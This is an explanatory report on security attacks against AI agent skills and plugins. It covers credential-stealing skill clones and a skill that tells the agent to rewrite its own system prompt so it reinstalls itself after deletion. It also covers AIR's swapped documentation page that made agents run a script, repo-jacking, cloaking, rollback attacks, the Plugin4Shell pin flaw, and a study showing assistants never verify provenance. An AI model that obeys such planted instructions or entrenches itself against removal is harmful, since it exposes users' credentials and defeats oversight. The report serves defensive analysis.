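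Vercel and GitHub removed the skills, listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report. They could not remove copies in other repositories and catalogues, or on users' computers. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that anyone who has already installed such a skill must remove it by hand. Deleting the skill does not stop the attacker from using credentials already taken.

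In a press release on the wider research, Zenity (2026) describes a malicious skill that instructs the agent to change its own system prompt so that it will reinstall the skill if someone deletes it. The company found dozens of malicious skills in public marketplaces. One stayed undetected for several months, passed 250,000 installations and entered the top 150 on a popular marketplace.

### What an installation count shows

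Zenity Labs added up the installation counters for the whole family of Paperclip clones and found more than 1.7 million installations by 2 August, with close to 300,000 each for several individual skills. Vercel counts installations rather than people, so the total doesn't show how many victims there were. Someone who installs six skills from one repository adds six to the total, and an automated system that sets up a fresh machine for every job could add to it many times a day.

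If most users installed the skills together, the 1.7 million installations would amount to roughly 300,000 installations of the whole set, by even fewer people. Some installations were also harmless at the time, because the files were clean until 11 July. After that date, a skill did damage only if an agent followed the setup guide or ran the attacker's version of Paperclip. The attacker could also have produced some of the installations. It is odd that a skill in an unknown copy had 2,264 installations after three days.

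The count can also be too low, because it leaves out people who got the files from another repository or catalogue. Zenity Labs says that it does not know the number of unique victims.

The count does show how visible the skills were. They stayed on a public trending list for weeks, where the large numbers probably led more people to install them. Their visibility matters for judging the marketplace, even if many installations harmed nobody.

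### TrojanPony, November 2026

On 26 November 2026, AIR reported a campaign called TrojanPony, in which an attacker had been publishing clones of popular programming skills on GitHub since July, some as "improved" versions. Zahn writes in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that the clones work like the originals apart from the malware. Installing or using a clone starts a program in the skill's folder that puts a trojan on Windows computers. The trojan downloads other components, including one that steals credentials.

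Five of the attacker's repositories, with 2,482 stars in total, reached lists of trending projects. The researchers suspect that the attacker bought stars to make the repositories look popular, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026).

In November the attacker also used a stolen access token to put the malware into 20 repositories that belonged to a real developer. One of these, learning-cmake, had about 3,300 stars. The usual advice to install skills only from the original author's repository protects against clones, but it would not have helped anyone who downloaded these projects, because the malware was in the developer's own repositories.

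AIR counted 487 public repositories that contained the malware on the day of its report. Of these, 413 were forks, which are copies of a repository made under other GitHub accounts. GitHub no longer hosts the account that first published the skills, but the forks remain. The total also includes repositories unrelated to skills, such as a supposed PC version of GTA VI. Bots made 50 forks of that one, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). The total therefore measures how many repositories offered the malware, not how many computers were infected or how many skills were malicious.

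On 29 November Zahn found that skills.sh still listed one of the clones, with a pass from each of three security scanners.

### How common are malicious skills?

Published estimates range from 0.16% to 26.1% of skills, mainly because they measure different things. A vulnerable skill contains something an attacker could exploit, though its author may be honest. A suspicious skill matches a pattern that often accompanies malware, so a person should check it. A confirmed malicious skill is one that someone has examined and found harmful by design.

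The highest figure comes from a January 2026 study, cited by Li and colleagues, that scanned 42,447 skills and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. The categories were prompt injection, data theft, excessive privileges and risks from outside components. The figure counts skills with vulnerabilities, which are not necessarily malicious.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned all 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted as of 3 February 2026. Their software found a critical issue in 534 of them, or 13.4%. Hidden instructions, malicious code and suspicious downloads all counted as critical. Suspicious downloads were by far the most common, appearing in 10.9% of all skills. A link to an unfamiliar website is enough to raise suspicion, but it may be harmless.

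The researchers then checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious, or 1.9% of the total. This is a minimum, because they did not have time to check every flagged skill. The true share could also be higher than 13.4%, because all the confirmed cases came from skills the software had flagged, and the study cannot show how many malicious skills the software missed.

The same scan found that 17.7% of skills fetch third-party content, such as web pages or forum posts, which exposes them to indirect prompt injection. But a skill that summarises the news needs such content to work, and banning every skill that fetches it would remove much of what people want from an agent.

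Koi's 341 malicious skills (11.9%) and Snyk's 76 come from the same marketplace in the same week. Snyk's team stopped before it had reviewed everything, so the gap doesn't mean that either count is wrong. Counting methods also differ. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count all versions of a skill as one, but count it again if it reappears under another name. When one attacker uploads hundreds of near-identical skills, the share of malicious skills partly reflects how active that attacker has been.

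The date also matters, because both teams examined ClawHub during ClawHavoc, when it was still small and a few busy accounts could make up a large part of the catalogue. Larger collections show a lower proportion of malicious skills. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that the antivirus company ESET analysed about 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and classed around 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as malicious. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports the lowest proportion, with 157 confirmed malicious skills among 98,380.

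| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 study cited by Li and colleagues | 42,447 | At least one vulnerability | not given | 26.1% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Critical issue found by software | 534 | 13.4% |
| Koi, 1 February 2026 | 2,857 | Malicious | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | over 10,700 | Malicious | 824 | about 7.7% |
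| ESET, reported by Expert Insights | about 900,000 | Suspicious | about 25,000 | about 2.8% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious by hand | 76 | 1.9% |
| ESET, reported by Expert Insights | about 900,000 | Malicious | over 3,000 | about 0.3% |
| *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious | 157 | 0.16% |

Paubox, which appears to describe the same ESET data, reports that malicious skills rose from about 600 to more than 3,000 between March and May 2026. The headline figure was this fivefold increase, but the number of skills scanned also rose, from 60,000 to nearly 900,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to about 0.3%.

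Some large collections can't support this kind of estimate. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 submitted skills. People may be more likely to submit a skill that already worries them, so the collection may not resemble what a marketplace offers.

Many of these numbers come from companies that sell security products or services. Snyk's report recommends Snyk's own scanner, Antiy's recommends its own security software, Zenity announced its findings together with a new service for testing skills, and ESET sells antivirus software. Their findings may well be right, but defining risk broadly helps these companies advertise. The confirmed cases deserve more weight because other people can check them. For instance, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published the addresses of eight malicious skills that were still available on ClawHub.

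Even if the share of malicious skills were known accurately, it would not measure a user's chance of installing one, because it counts an unused skill the same as one with 300,000 installations. In February 2026 Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, but by July the Paperclip clones were on that marketplace's trending list.

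## What can change between the publisher's server and the agent?

An instruction file, or anything it links to, can change after someone has checked it. A hosting attack changes the content served from the legitimate address, while a transport attack changes the content on its way to the agent without altering the publisher's copy.

An investigator can tell a hosting problem from a transport problem by comparing the agent's copy of the file with the one on the publisher's server. If the hostile line appears only in the agent's copy, the file was changed in transit. Nearly all the published evidence concerns hosting, and nobody appears to have documented an attack that altered an instruction file on its way to an agent.

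### AIR's clean skill and its replaceable page

In an experiment published on 22 June 2026, AIR got its skill into a popular GitHub repository. The skill became hostile without any change to its files. The researchers, Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo, say they prepared the experiment in less than an hour. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs the experiment from AIR's report and traces on GitHub.

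They wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which interviewed the user about a brand and then built a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. The skill was well written and contained no malicious code. Its first phase told the agent to read the Stitch documentation at a linked address, install whatever was missing and spare the user the technical details. The address belonged to AIR, not Google, but an honest author might write the same instructions for a new tool that changes often.

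AIR then opened a pull request to add the skill to the repository, which held 156 skills, and the maintainers merged it after a few days. Next, AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. According to The Hacker News, the link at first led to the genuine Stitch documentation.

Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. Based on these messages, AIR reports that it reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts.

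This count is better than a marketplace's installation counter in one respect, because each message came from a script that an agent had run. But the figure is AIR's own, and The Hacker News points out that nobody has confirmed it independently and that AIR was launching a managed skill marketplace at the time. The method is easier to check than the count. Hoppe found the file still in the public repository in September 2026, with the link in place, and criminals had already used the same trick for months.

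The skill's text and hash never changed, so a check of its files had nothing to detect before or after AIR replaced the page.

### Outside pages and packages

AIR later found the same weakness in 17,822 of 142,836 skills (12.5%), which pointed to external instruction sources that AIR considered untrusted. Most of those pages may be harmless, but someone outside the review could change a skill's behaviour by editing one.

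*50 percent of skills include external packages and urls*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, gives a much higher number, but it counts any outside package or web address, including addresses from which the agent takes no instructions. AIR's narrower count is closer to the risk its experiment demonstrated, though it depends on AIR's judgement of which sources deserve trust.

Legitimate skills often need outside text. A skill called agents-sdk, listed on skills.sh (2026), directs the agent to fetch current documentation from one of Cloudflare's GitHub repositories. Snyk's scanner gave the skill a medium risk rating, partly because the agent reads public material that can influence its actions. The warning is accurate, but there is a good reason for the link, since a model's own knowledge of a programming library is often out of date. Because the link points to the repository's main branch,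 the agent gets whatever the maintainers most recently accepted. A link to a specific commit would always return the same text, but that documentation would gradually become outdated.

Software packages create a similar problem. A Python script can list the packages it needs in a comment at the top, using the PEP 723 format, and a tool called uv installs them before running the script. If the list names a package without giving a version, uv normally picks the newest one available at the time. The reviewer may have examined a harmless version on Monday, and a user who installs the skill on Wednesday may get a hostile one that the package's owner released on Tuesday.

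SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* demonstrates this route and stresses that neither PEP 723 nor uv is at fault. The specification recommends pinning the version, but authors can leave it out, and a malicious author has a reason to. SafeDep says the problem exists for any open-source package and advises users to pin versions, examine the packages by hand before running the script, and run the script in a sandbox.

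Fixing the version works fairly well for packages, because public libraries such as PyPI do not let an owner replace the files of an existing release. The author should also fix the versions of any further packages that the first one depends on, because those could otherwise change too. An ordinary web page has no version to fix, and its owner can rewrite it without leaving a public record. But a hostile page works only if the model reads it and follows its instructions, whereas a hostile package runs without the model seeing its code.

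### Repositories and domains that change hands

Like skills.sh, the marketplace SkillsDirectory is a catalogue of links. Both sites' installation tools download skills from the authors' GitHub repositories, whereas ClawHub stores and distributes the files itself.

A marketplace that links to GitHub repositories is exposed to repository takeover. When GitHub users change their username, GitHub redirects old links to the new name, but the old username becomes available to others. If a stranger registers it and creates a repository with the same name as the original, the old link leads to the stranger's files, while the marketplace listing stays the same.

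GitHub prevents some of these takeovers by permanently retiring the old combination of username and repository name, but only for repositories above a certain level of use. GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024) says the limit exists because retired names can inconvenience users.

In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested whether this protection covers skills. They collected 238,180 skills and looked for listings that pointed to abandoned GitHub usernames. They registered those usernames and checked whether GitHub would accept the old repository names, but did not create the repositories, so existing redirects kept working. Seven repositories could be taken over, and 121 skills depended on them, 77 on skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory.

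The vulnerable skills on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, but one had 2,032, so GitHub's threshold does not protect every skill that people use. The number of vulnerable skills could be higher, because the researchers had to register accounts by hand and tested only repositories with at least five stars. They kept the usernames so that attackers could not claim them.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, which is mainly about a flaw in how agents check pins, gives much larger figures for this kind of takeover, which AIR calls SkillJacking. It reports that 925 skills and 134,000 agents were affected, an average of about 145 agents per skill. The summary does not explain how AIR counted agents, so the number could reflect installations instead of agents that loaded a changed file. The figures may also be larger because AIR searched a larger catalogue or included repositories with fewer than five stars.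 For now, Holzbauer and colleagues provide the better evidence that takeover is possible, but its scale remains uncertain.

They recommended that marketplaces distribute the files directly, as ClawHub does. This would remove the dependence on GitHub usernames and fix many broken listings. During their collection, 21,800 skills indexed by the marketplaces were no longer in the repositories listed. But with central storage, an author's correction reaches users only when the marketplace updates its copy, and an intruder at the marketplace could alter many skills at once.

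Domain names can also end up with the wrong owner. Documentation often uses made-up web addresses as examples. The address example.com is reserved for this purpose, but many other addresses that look like placeholders are ordinary domains that anyone can buy. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the company Manifold Security found such domains in 349 skills and 359,000 files on GitHub. On macOS, the company observed the domains redirecting some visitors to scams.

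The 349 skills may not have sent any agent to those domains, since a skill may mention an address only to show what a command looks like, and the agent may replace it with the user's own. The scams targeted people, and no agent is known to have received hostile instructions from one of these domains. But the owner of such a domain could publish such instructions there at any time.

Unused domains have become more dangerous. In 2014, researchers found that parked domains, which are unused domains that show advertising, sent visitors to malicious sites less than 5% of the time, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Security MEA's *Infoblox Warns of Rising Threats from Parked Domains* reports that in recent experiments by the security company Infoblox, more than 90% of visits led to scams, illegal content, malware or scareware (false security warnings). The experiments covered general web traffic,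 not agents, but they suggest that an abandoned address in a skill may not lead to a harmless error page.

### What HTTPS guarantees and what it leaves open

HTTPS is the encrypted form of the protocol that delivers web pages. Before the agent's software accepts a file, it checks that the server holds a valid certificate for the domain in the address. The encryption then prevents the simplest transport attack, in which someone on the route, such as the operator of a café's wireless network, reads the file or changes it unnoticed.

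HTTPS protects only the connection between the agent and the server that answers. It does not show who wrote the file or whether it is the version that someone reviewed. If an intruder on the publisher's server adds a hostile line, HTTPS delivers that line intact. This would be a hosting attack, and the user's browser would still show the usual padlock.

The nearest known case at a major host happened in May 2026, when an attacker used a malicious editor extension to compromise a GitHub employee's computer and copied roughly 3,800 of the company's internal repositories. Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* reports GitHub's assessment that customer repositories were not affected. The attack shows that intruders can get inside the company that hosts most skills, but it does not show that they changed any skill there.

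Many publishers also use a content delivery network, a company that keeps copies of a website on servers around the world so that pages load quickly. The agent's encrypted connection usually ends at the delivery network's server, not the publisher's. An intruder in the delivery network could change its copy without changing the publisher's original. No known incident of this kind involves an instruction file.

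An attacker can also redirect the publisher's domain. The domain name system (DNS) translates a website's name into the numerical address of a server, so an attacker who breaks into the publisher's DNS account can point the name at another server. Certificate authorities issue certificates to anyone who can show control of a domain, so the attacker can obtain a valid one, and the agent's HTTPS connection looks normal. There is no documented case of an attacker delivering an instruction file this way.

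Redirects are harder to judge because websites use them all the time. A server may answer a request by sending the agent to a different address, possibly under another domain. HTTPS protects each connection separately but does not check whether the final domain is related to the first. A company that allows downloads only from a list of trusted domains should apply the list to the final address as well.

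A cache can give an agent an outdated file even when there is no attacker and the publisher's server and the connection to it are both sound. Caches keep a copy of a file to avoid downloading it again. If a publisher removes a dangerous line from a skill, agents that rely on a cached copy may keep following that line until the copy expires.

Finally, a server can send different content to different visitors. A request usually reveals the visitor's network address and includes a label that identifies the software, so a server may be able to tell a coding agent from a person's browser. A reviewer who opens a link in a browser could then see harmless documentation while the agent receives hostile instructions from the same URL, which makes the attack hard to detect.

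Criminals already use this method, called cloaking, against people. TechRadar's *'A foundational block of modern cybercrime'* describes about 15,500 domains that showed investment scams only to selected victims. Redirects from placeholder domains to scams were cloaked too. There appears to be no documented incident in which a server gave agents a hostile instruction file and showed people a clean one, but the technique would need little adaptation. A reviewer can reduce the risk by downloading the page using the same software and network as the agent.

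### Where to keep the hash

An agent can use a hash to detect a changed file only if the attacker cannot also change the hash. Suppose a publisher offers the meeting-minutes skill on its website. On Monday, the hash of SKILL.md begins with 4e1c, and the publisher lists that hash on the same server. An agent that downloads the skill computes the hash itself, gets 4e1c, and accepts the file.

On Tuesday, an intruder on the server adds a line that sends every set of minutes to an outside address. The intruder then computes the file's new hash, which begins with 9b07, in less than a second and writes it into the list. An agent that downloads both the file and the list finds that the hashes match and accepts the poisoned file.

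Suppose a company reviewed the skill on Monday and stored 4e1c in its own records. On Tuesday its agent downloads the file, computes 9b07 and finds that the two differ. The company can then refuse the file until someone has looked at it. To hide the change, the intruder would also have to break into the company's records.

The result depends on what the attacker controls:

| What the attacker changes | Hash on the same server as the file | Publisher's hash on a separate server | Hash stored by the company after review |
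|---|---|---|---|
| The server that holds the file | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The file and the publisher's published hash | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| The skill, before the company's review | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| A web page that the skill links to | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The third row assumes that the attacker also controls what the publisher releases, and that the reviewer misses the malicious line. The last row describes AIR's experiment. A mismatch with a hash stored elsewhere shows only that the file has changed. Honest corrections also cause mismatches, so someone still has to decide whether each change is acceptable.

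Cloudflare's *Agent Skills Discovery via Well-Known URIs* (last updated 12 March 2026), a draft convention for websites to list their skills in an index, also relies on hashes. It requires an agent's software to hash each download and reject any file whose hash does not match the one in the index.

The draft lets the skill's file sit on a different server from the index, and the hash helps most when it does. If the publisher keeps the index on its own server and the files on a delivery network, an intruder in the delivery network can change a file but not the hash, so the agent rejects the download. The check also catches damaged files, and outdated ones if the index is current. If the agent has cached both the old index and the old file, however, the two match and the check doesn't detect that they are outdated.

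Publishers may keep a skill file and the index containing its hash on the same site. The Website Specification, a site that offers a skill about good web design, does this. Evil Martians' *Ship agent skills like packages* shows an index with a skill at the company's own domain. An intruder who controls such a domain can replace both the file and its hash, as in the Tuesday example. Under the proposal, the agent can't detect the replacement unless it has another record to compare with.

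Agents could have such a record, because the draft tells them to remember the hash of each skill they have downloaded. But the draft uses this hash to avoid unnecessary downloads. If the hash in the index is unchanged, the agent can keep its copy. Otherwise, it fetches the new file and checks it against the new hash, so it would treat the intruder's version as an ordinary update. A runtime could instead ask for approval whenever the hash changes, though users may tire of being asked if skills change often.

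The draft also does not require the publisher to sign the index, so the agent cannot tell whether the publisher or an intruder wrote it. And it accepts indexes in an older format that contains no hashes. An intruder who controls the index gains little from the old format, since they can write a matching hash anyway. But publishers who never upgrade leave their users without any check.

In its draft, Cloudflare treats the hash as an incomplete defence and recommends that agents accept skills only from a list of trusted domains and not run a skill's scripts by default. It also advises website owners to restrict who can write to the folder containing the index. It notes only that external instruction sources raise further questions of trust.

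Another Internet-Draft, published in March 2026 through the IETF (2026), an internet standards body, has agents check a skill's address instead of its contents. The publisher declares how its skills' addresses must begin, and an agent must reject a skill from anywhere else. This would stop a listing that points to an unrelated domain. It would not detect Tuesday's intruder, who changed the file at its proper address, and probably not a repository takeover, because the attacker's repository has the same address as the original.

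### What a server can do with signed files

A digital signature solves part of the problem that the hash does not. The publisher signs each file with a private key kept off the web server, so an intruder on the server cannot produce a valid signature for a changed file. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, recommends in its *Agentic Skills Top 10 v0.5* that publishers sign every skill and that runtimes refuse unsigned ones.

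An intruder can still choose which signed files to deliver, and when. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for protecting software updates even when an attacker has compromised the server, lists the attacks this allows. Three apply directly to skills, although nobody appears to have documented their use against instruction files.

In a rollback attack, the server delivers an old version as if it were the latest. Suppose the first version of the meeting-minutes skill sends a copy of the minutes to a backup address. The publisher later gives up the address's domain and releases a second version without the backup step. A stranger buys the domain. If an intruder makes the server deliver the first version again, agents accept it because its signature is still valid, and they send the minutes to the stranger.

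A freeze attack works on agents that already have the first version. The server keeps reporting no updates, so they never learn about the correction. An outdated cache can have the same effect by accident. A freeze could also keep an agent from learning that a marketplace has withdrawn a malicious skill.

In a mix-and-match attack, the server combines files from different releases. For example, a skill might email the finished minutes of a meeting. In its first version, SKILL.md tells the agent to ask the user for approval, and the script then sends the email. In the second version, the script asks for approval itself, so the author removes that step from SKILL.md. Each version is safe on its own, but if the server delivers the new SKILL.md with the old script, the email goes out without anyone asking the user, even though both files have valid signatures.

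TUF counters these attacks by signing information about the whole collection as well as the files. Version numbers may only rise, and the agent's software stores the highest number it has seen so that it can reject a rollback. A signed list of which versions belong together exposes wrong combinations. Another signed statement expires after a short time, and if the server cannot supply a fresh one, the software treats this as a sign of a possible freeze. It cannot force the server to deliver the update.

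Simpler designs cover some of this. Cloudflare's draft packs a multi-file skill into one archive with a single hash, so a server cannot mix old and new files within that skill without changing the hash. OWASP recommends signing a Merkle root, one hash that covers every entry in a marketplace's catalogue, to prevent a server from combining entries from different days. But last month's catalogue also has a valid signature, so the agent still needs a date or version number to recognise it as old.

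Signing is extra work for small publishers, who have to protect a key and replace it if someone steals it. A marketplace could do most of this work for them, but the signature would then show only that the marketplace distributed the file, not that the author wrote it. Attackers also have easier options now, such as uploading a clone or editing a linked page. A marketplace that starts signing its skills would therefore gain more at first from dealing with outside links than from adopting every protection in TUF.

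## What do pins, approvals, provenance records and scanners prove?

Each of these checks can establish one narrow fact about an instruction file. A pin can show that the file is the version someone reviewed, and an approval can show that a user agreed to a request. A provenance record can show who signed or built the file. A scanner's pass means only that the scanner found nothing it recognises as dangerous. A hostile file can pass all of these checks, and the checks have sometimes failed to establish even these facts.

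### Pins and the missing comparison

A pin is useful only if the runtime hashes the files it receives and refuses them unless the result matches the approved hash. Asking the server for the right version is not enough, because the server may send something else.

People often extend coding agents with plugins, packages that can combine skills with hooks and connections to outside tools. Many plugins come from Git repositories, where a 40-character hash identifies each commit, or saved state. A marketplace can list a commit's hash next to a plugin, and the runtime should then install that commit even if the repository's owner has since published a newer one.

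In May 2026 AIR found that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but never checked which commit they had received. It published the flaw as Plugin4Shell on 17 September. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would install it while still treating the pin as honoured.

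Suppose a company reviews a plugin that contains the meeting-minutes skill and pins it to the commit whose hash begins with 7d20. An attacker later takes over the repository. The agent requests 7d20 but receives files from a commit whose hash begins with c83f. The company's catalogue still lists 7d20, so an administrator who checks it sees the approved version. According to The Next Web's report on AIR's finding, one more line of code would prevent this by comparing the requested and received hashes and stopping the installation if they differ.

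The attacker needs control of the repository, which could come from a stolen account or a change of owner. Pins are meant to protect users in this situation. If the owner stays honest and keeps the account secure, a pin mostly protects users from accidental changes.

Even an entirely trustworthy marketplace may not prevent the attack, because the agent, not the marketplace, resolves the pin to files. AIR notes that marketplaces could reduce the risk by accepting plugins only from certain hosting services, but this would exclude services that the agents officially support and would not help Gemini CLI users.

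AIR describes the attack as zero-click, meaning the victim doesn't have to do anything once a plugin is installed. How far this is true probably depends on the update settings. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot's command-line tool automatically updates plugins from its built-in marketplace when a session starts in a trusted folder, but it does this for other marketplaces only if the user or their company has turned on automatic updates. Otherwise, the user would presumably have to install or update the plugin by hand before the attack could work.

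On 27 September 2026, the technology site Digital Matters compared AIR's list of fixes with the vendors' pages. Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes*, which collects GitHub's announcements, has more recent evidence for Copilot.

| Product | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June 2026 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June, but the release notes don't mention it |
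| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | The public list of changes includes the check, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | Digital Matters found none on 27 September, and the late-November notes collected by Releasebot don't announce one |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it is retiring the product, and it had moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June |

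GitHub may have fixed Copilot without announcing it, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. Until GitHub confirms a fix, Copilot users have little reason to rely on a pin. GitHub's documentation describes installations pinned to a commit as "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves", which can change what a repository serves, but this is true only if the runtime compares what the repository serves with the pin.

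Digital Matters also found no CVE number for the flaw. Security software commonly uses these numbers to recognise known vulnerabilities, so a company that relies on them to find outdated software could miss an unpatched agent.

AIR benefits from publicity about the flaw because it sells a managed marketplace that it says was not affected. The Codex changelog entry independently supports the technical finding. AIR's headline figure of millions of affected agents is weaker evidence, because it seems to reflect how many people use the four products rather than how many had a pinned plugin from a repository that an attacker could control.

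Many plugins may not have a pin. Red Hat (2026) describes updates to Claude Code plugins as having no version pinning or content hash, so a user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is currently in its repository. AIR presents pinning as the industry's standard answer to changed code. Both descriptions can be accurate because pins are optional. In Copilot's catalogue format, for example, a marketplace may leave out the hash, and the plugin's content can then change without breaking any rule.

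Even a working hash comparison can't detect a hostile line that the reviewer missed or, as AIR's swapped documentation page showed, a change to a web page that the skill links to. If the runtime compares hashes only during installation, a malicious program can also edit the installed files afterwards without being detected. The runtime could prevent this by computing the hash again each time it loads the skill, which takes very little time for a folder of text files.

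### Approvals and the consent gap

An approval shows that someone agreed to the request on the screen, but not that they understood everything the agent could do as a result. This difference is called the consent gap.

After the approval, the agent may be able to take actions that the skill doesn't declare. If the user relies on the declaration, they have not knowingly granted those actions.

The meeting-minutes skill might declare that it reads the user's notes, writes the minutes and runs a script that checks dates. These actions make up D. If the runtime lets the agent run any command with the user's own access, A also includes reading saved passwords, deleting other projects and sending files to a stranger, all of which belong to A − D. A user who clicks "allow" with only meeting notes in mind also approves access to the passwords.

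A runtime can narrow the gap by making A smaller. For example, it could limit this skill to one folder and block network access. The skill then couldn't reach the passwords or the stranger's server, even if someone added a hostile line to it.

A skill's author can also narrow the gap by making D larger, but this doesn't make the user safer. A skill that declares access to every file and website leaves nothing in A − D, yet it can still steal all the user's files. A small gap is therefore reassuring only if D is also small.

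Some harmful actions fall within D. For example, a skill that declares it emails the minutes could send them to the wrong person. The notation treats sending an email as one action unless the declaration specifies the recipients. Most skills describe their actions in ordinary prose, which makes D imprecise, and some runtimes ignore formal declarations. The notation shows where to look for undeclared powers, but no one can calculate the gap exactly for a typical skill.

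The powers available to a skill can also grow after the user approves it. Suppose the user approves the meeting-minutes skill in March and connects the agent to their work email in June. If the approval still applies, the skill can now make the agent read and send email, even though nobody has changed it. A safer runtime would limit the approval to the powers available in March and ask again before the skill could use the new ones.

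Approval screens can be misleading. Releasebot lists a fix to Copilot from 25 November 2026 for some editors that connect to it, whose approval prompts had shown a description of a command instead of the command. An inaccurate description would have hidden what was about to run. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found a flaw in six coding assistants that bypasses approval.

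Broad approvals cause trouble even when the prompt is accurate, as the backup-script demonstration with Anthropic's PowerPoint skill showed.

### Why approval should depend on the version

A runtime has to record what the user approved, and the easiest way is to store the skill's name. For example, a user approves a skill called meeting-minutes on Monday, and the runtime records that name as allowed. On Tuesday an attacker changes the skill's instructions but not its name. When the agent next loads the skill, the runtime finds Monday's approval and continues without asking the user, who never approved the new instructions.

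Names are also poor identifiers because two different things can share one. Releasebot lists two recent Copilot fixes for this problem. Until 26 November, approving an MCP server's tools could also approve Copilot's own requests, such as shell commands, if the server's name matched one of Copilot's built-in permission types. Before an earlier fix in version 1.0.115, turning on one skill could also turn on another plugin's skill with the same name.

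According to GitHub's documentation, if a project contains a skill with the same name as one from an installed plugin, Copilot silently ignores the plugin's version. This is sensible for developers who want to customise a skill for one project, but it also means the same skill name can refer to different text when the user opens a different folder. A user who has reviewed only the plugin's version may not notice.

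Version numbers do not solve this problem. A plugin's author writes the number by hand, so someone who makes a hostile edit can leave it unchanged. In Copilot's plugin format, the number is optional.

Version-bound approval stores a hash of the skill with its name, so the runtime asks for approval again after an edit. The hash should cover the whole folder, including scripts and reference files. If it covered only SKILL.md, an attacker could change a script without triggering a new request.

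The disadvantage is the number of prompts. Someone with 20 skills that each change once a month would see 240 a year, nearly all for harmless corrections. People who see that many prompts tend to accept them without reading. A runtime could make each one quicker to read by showing only the changed lines. A company could also have one person review each new version for all its employees, so most users never see a prompt.

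Another option is to ask for approval again only if a new version requests more permissions, as phones do when an app first wants to use the camera. This reduces interruptions but suits skills less well. If the meeting-minutes skill already has permission to send email, an attacker can change the recipient without requesting new permissions. Comparing permissions would miss that edit, which the hash would detect.

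### Provenance records that agents do not check

A provenance record is useful only if someone checks it. The checking software must confirm that the signature is mathematically valid, that it belongs to the file and that the signer is the expected one. The signer check is necessary because anyone can produce a valid signature under their own name.

Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested whether agents make such checks on their own. Shan pre-registered the main hypothesis, design and analysis plan on 22 August 2026, before the first trial on 30 August, so that the analysis could not be changed to a more convenient one after the results were known. The only recorded departure from the plan was replacing a model that had produced no usable output in the pilot trials.

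Shan used six research software projects, three for supercomputers and three for quantum computing. In each trial, an assistant received a copy of one project inside an isolated container and was asked to install it. Most copies contained one or more of four trust signals:

- a software bill of materials, which lists the program's components
- a signed release, which lets anyone with the right public key check who released the file
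- a build attestation, a signed statement from the build system about what it built and from which source
- a channel declaration, which lists the project's official accounts and contact points

Of these, only the signed release and the build attestation are provenance records. Some copies had a signature or attestation from the wrong signer, to imitate a forged or hijacked release. Others had no added signal, or reproduced contradictions in the project's descriptions of itself. Shan measured behaviour from the container's logs of opened files and executed commands, so an assistant couldn't earn credit just by claiming it had checked.

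The main study had 1,920 trials with three models. In 9 trials (0.5%), the assistant opened a trust signal before deciding whether to install. No assistant ran a command to verify one. Shan then tested three more capable models in a smaller supplement and found similar results.

| Model | Part of the study | Trials | Opened a signal in time | Verified a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Main | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
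| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Main | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Main | 360 | 9 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Supplement | 72 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 | Supplement | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Supplement | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.5% figure depends heavily on which models are included. Qwen, a small model that runs on a laptop, accounts for 1,200 of the 1,920 trials and typically finished in two steps, so it hardly explored the project. Without Qwen the share rises to 1.25%, and for Claude Sonnet 5 alone it is 2.5%. In three of Sonnet's nine cases, it opened a signal but never reached the point of installing anything. The more important result, that no model verified anything, holds whichever models are included.

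Adding signals made no measurable difference. Assistants opened one in 8 of 1,344 trials with added signals and in none of the 384 trials without them. The ninth case came from the copies with contradictory descriptions. Copies with all four signals did no better than the others. The study could not show whether assistants can recognise the wrong signer, because none of them reached the step where a forged signature looks different from a genuine one.

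Half of the main trials used a runtime that asked for approval before each command. Shan found 3 positive trials in that half and 6 in the other, too few to show whether the approval step made the assistants more careful. A script accepted all 4,498 requests, so the trials don't show what a human reviewer would have noticed.

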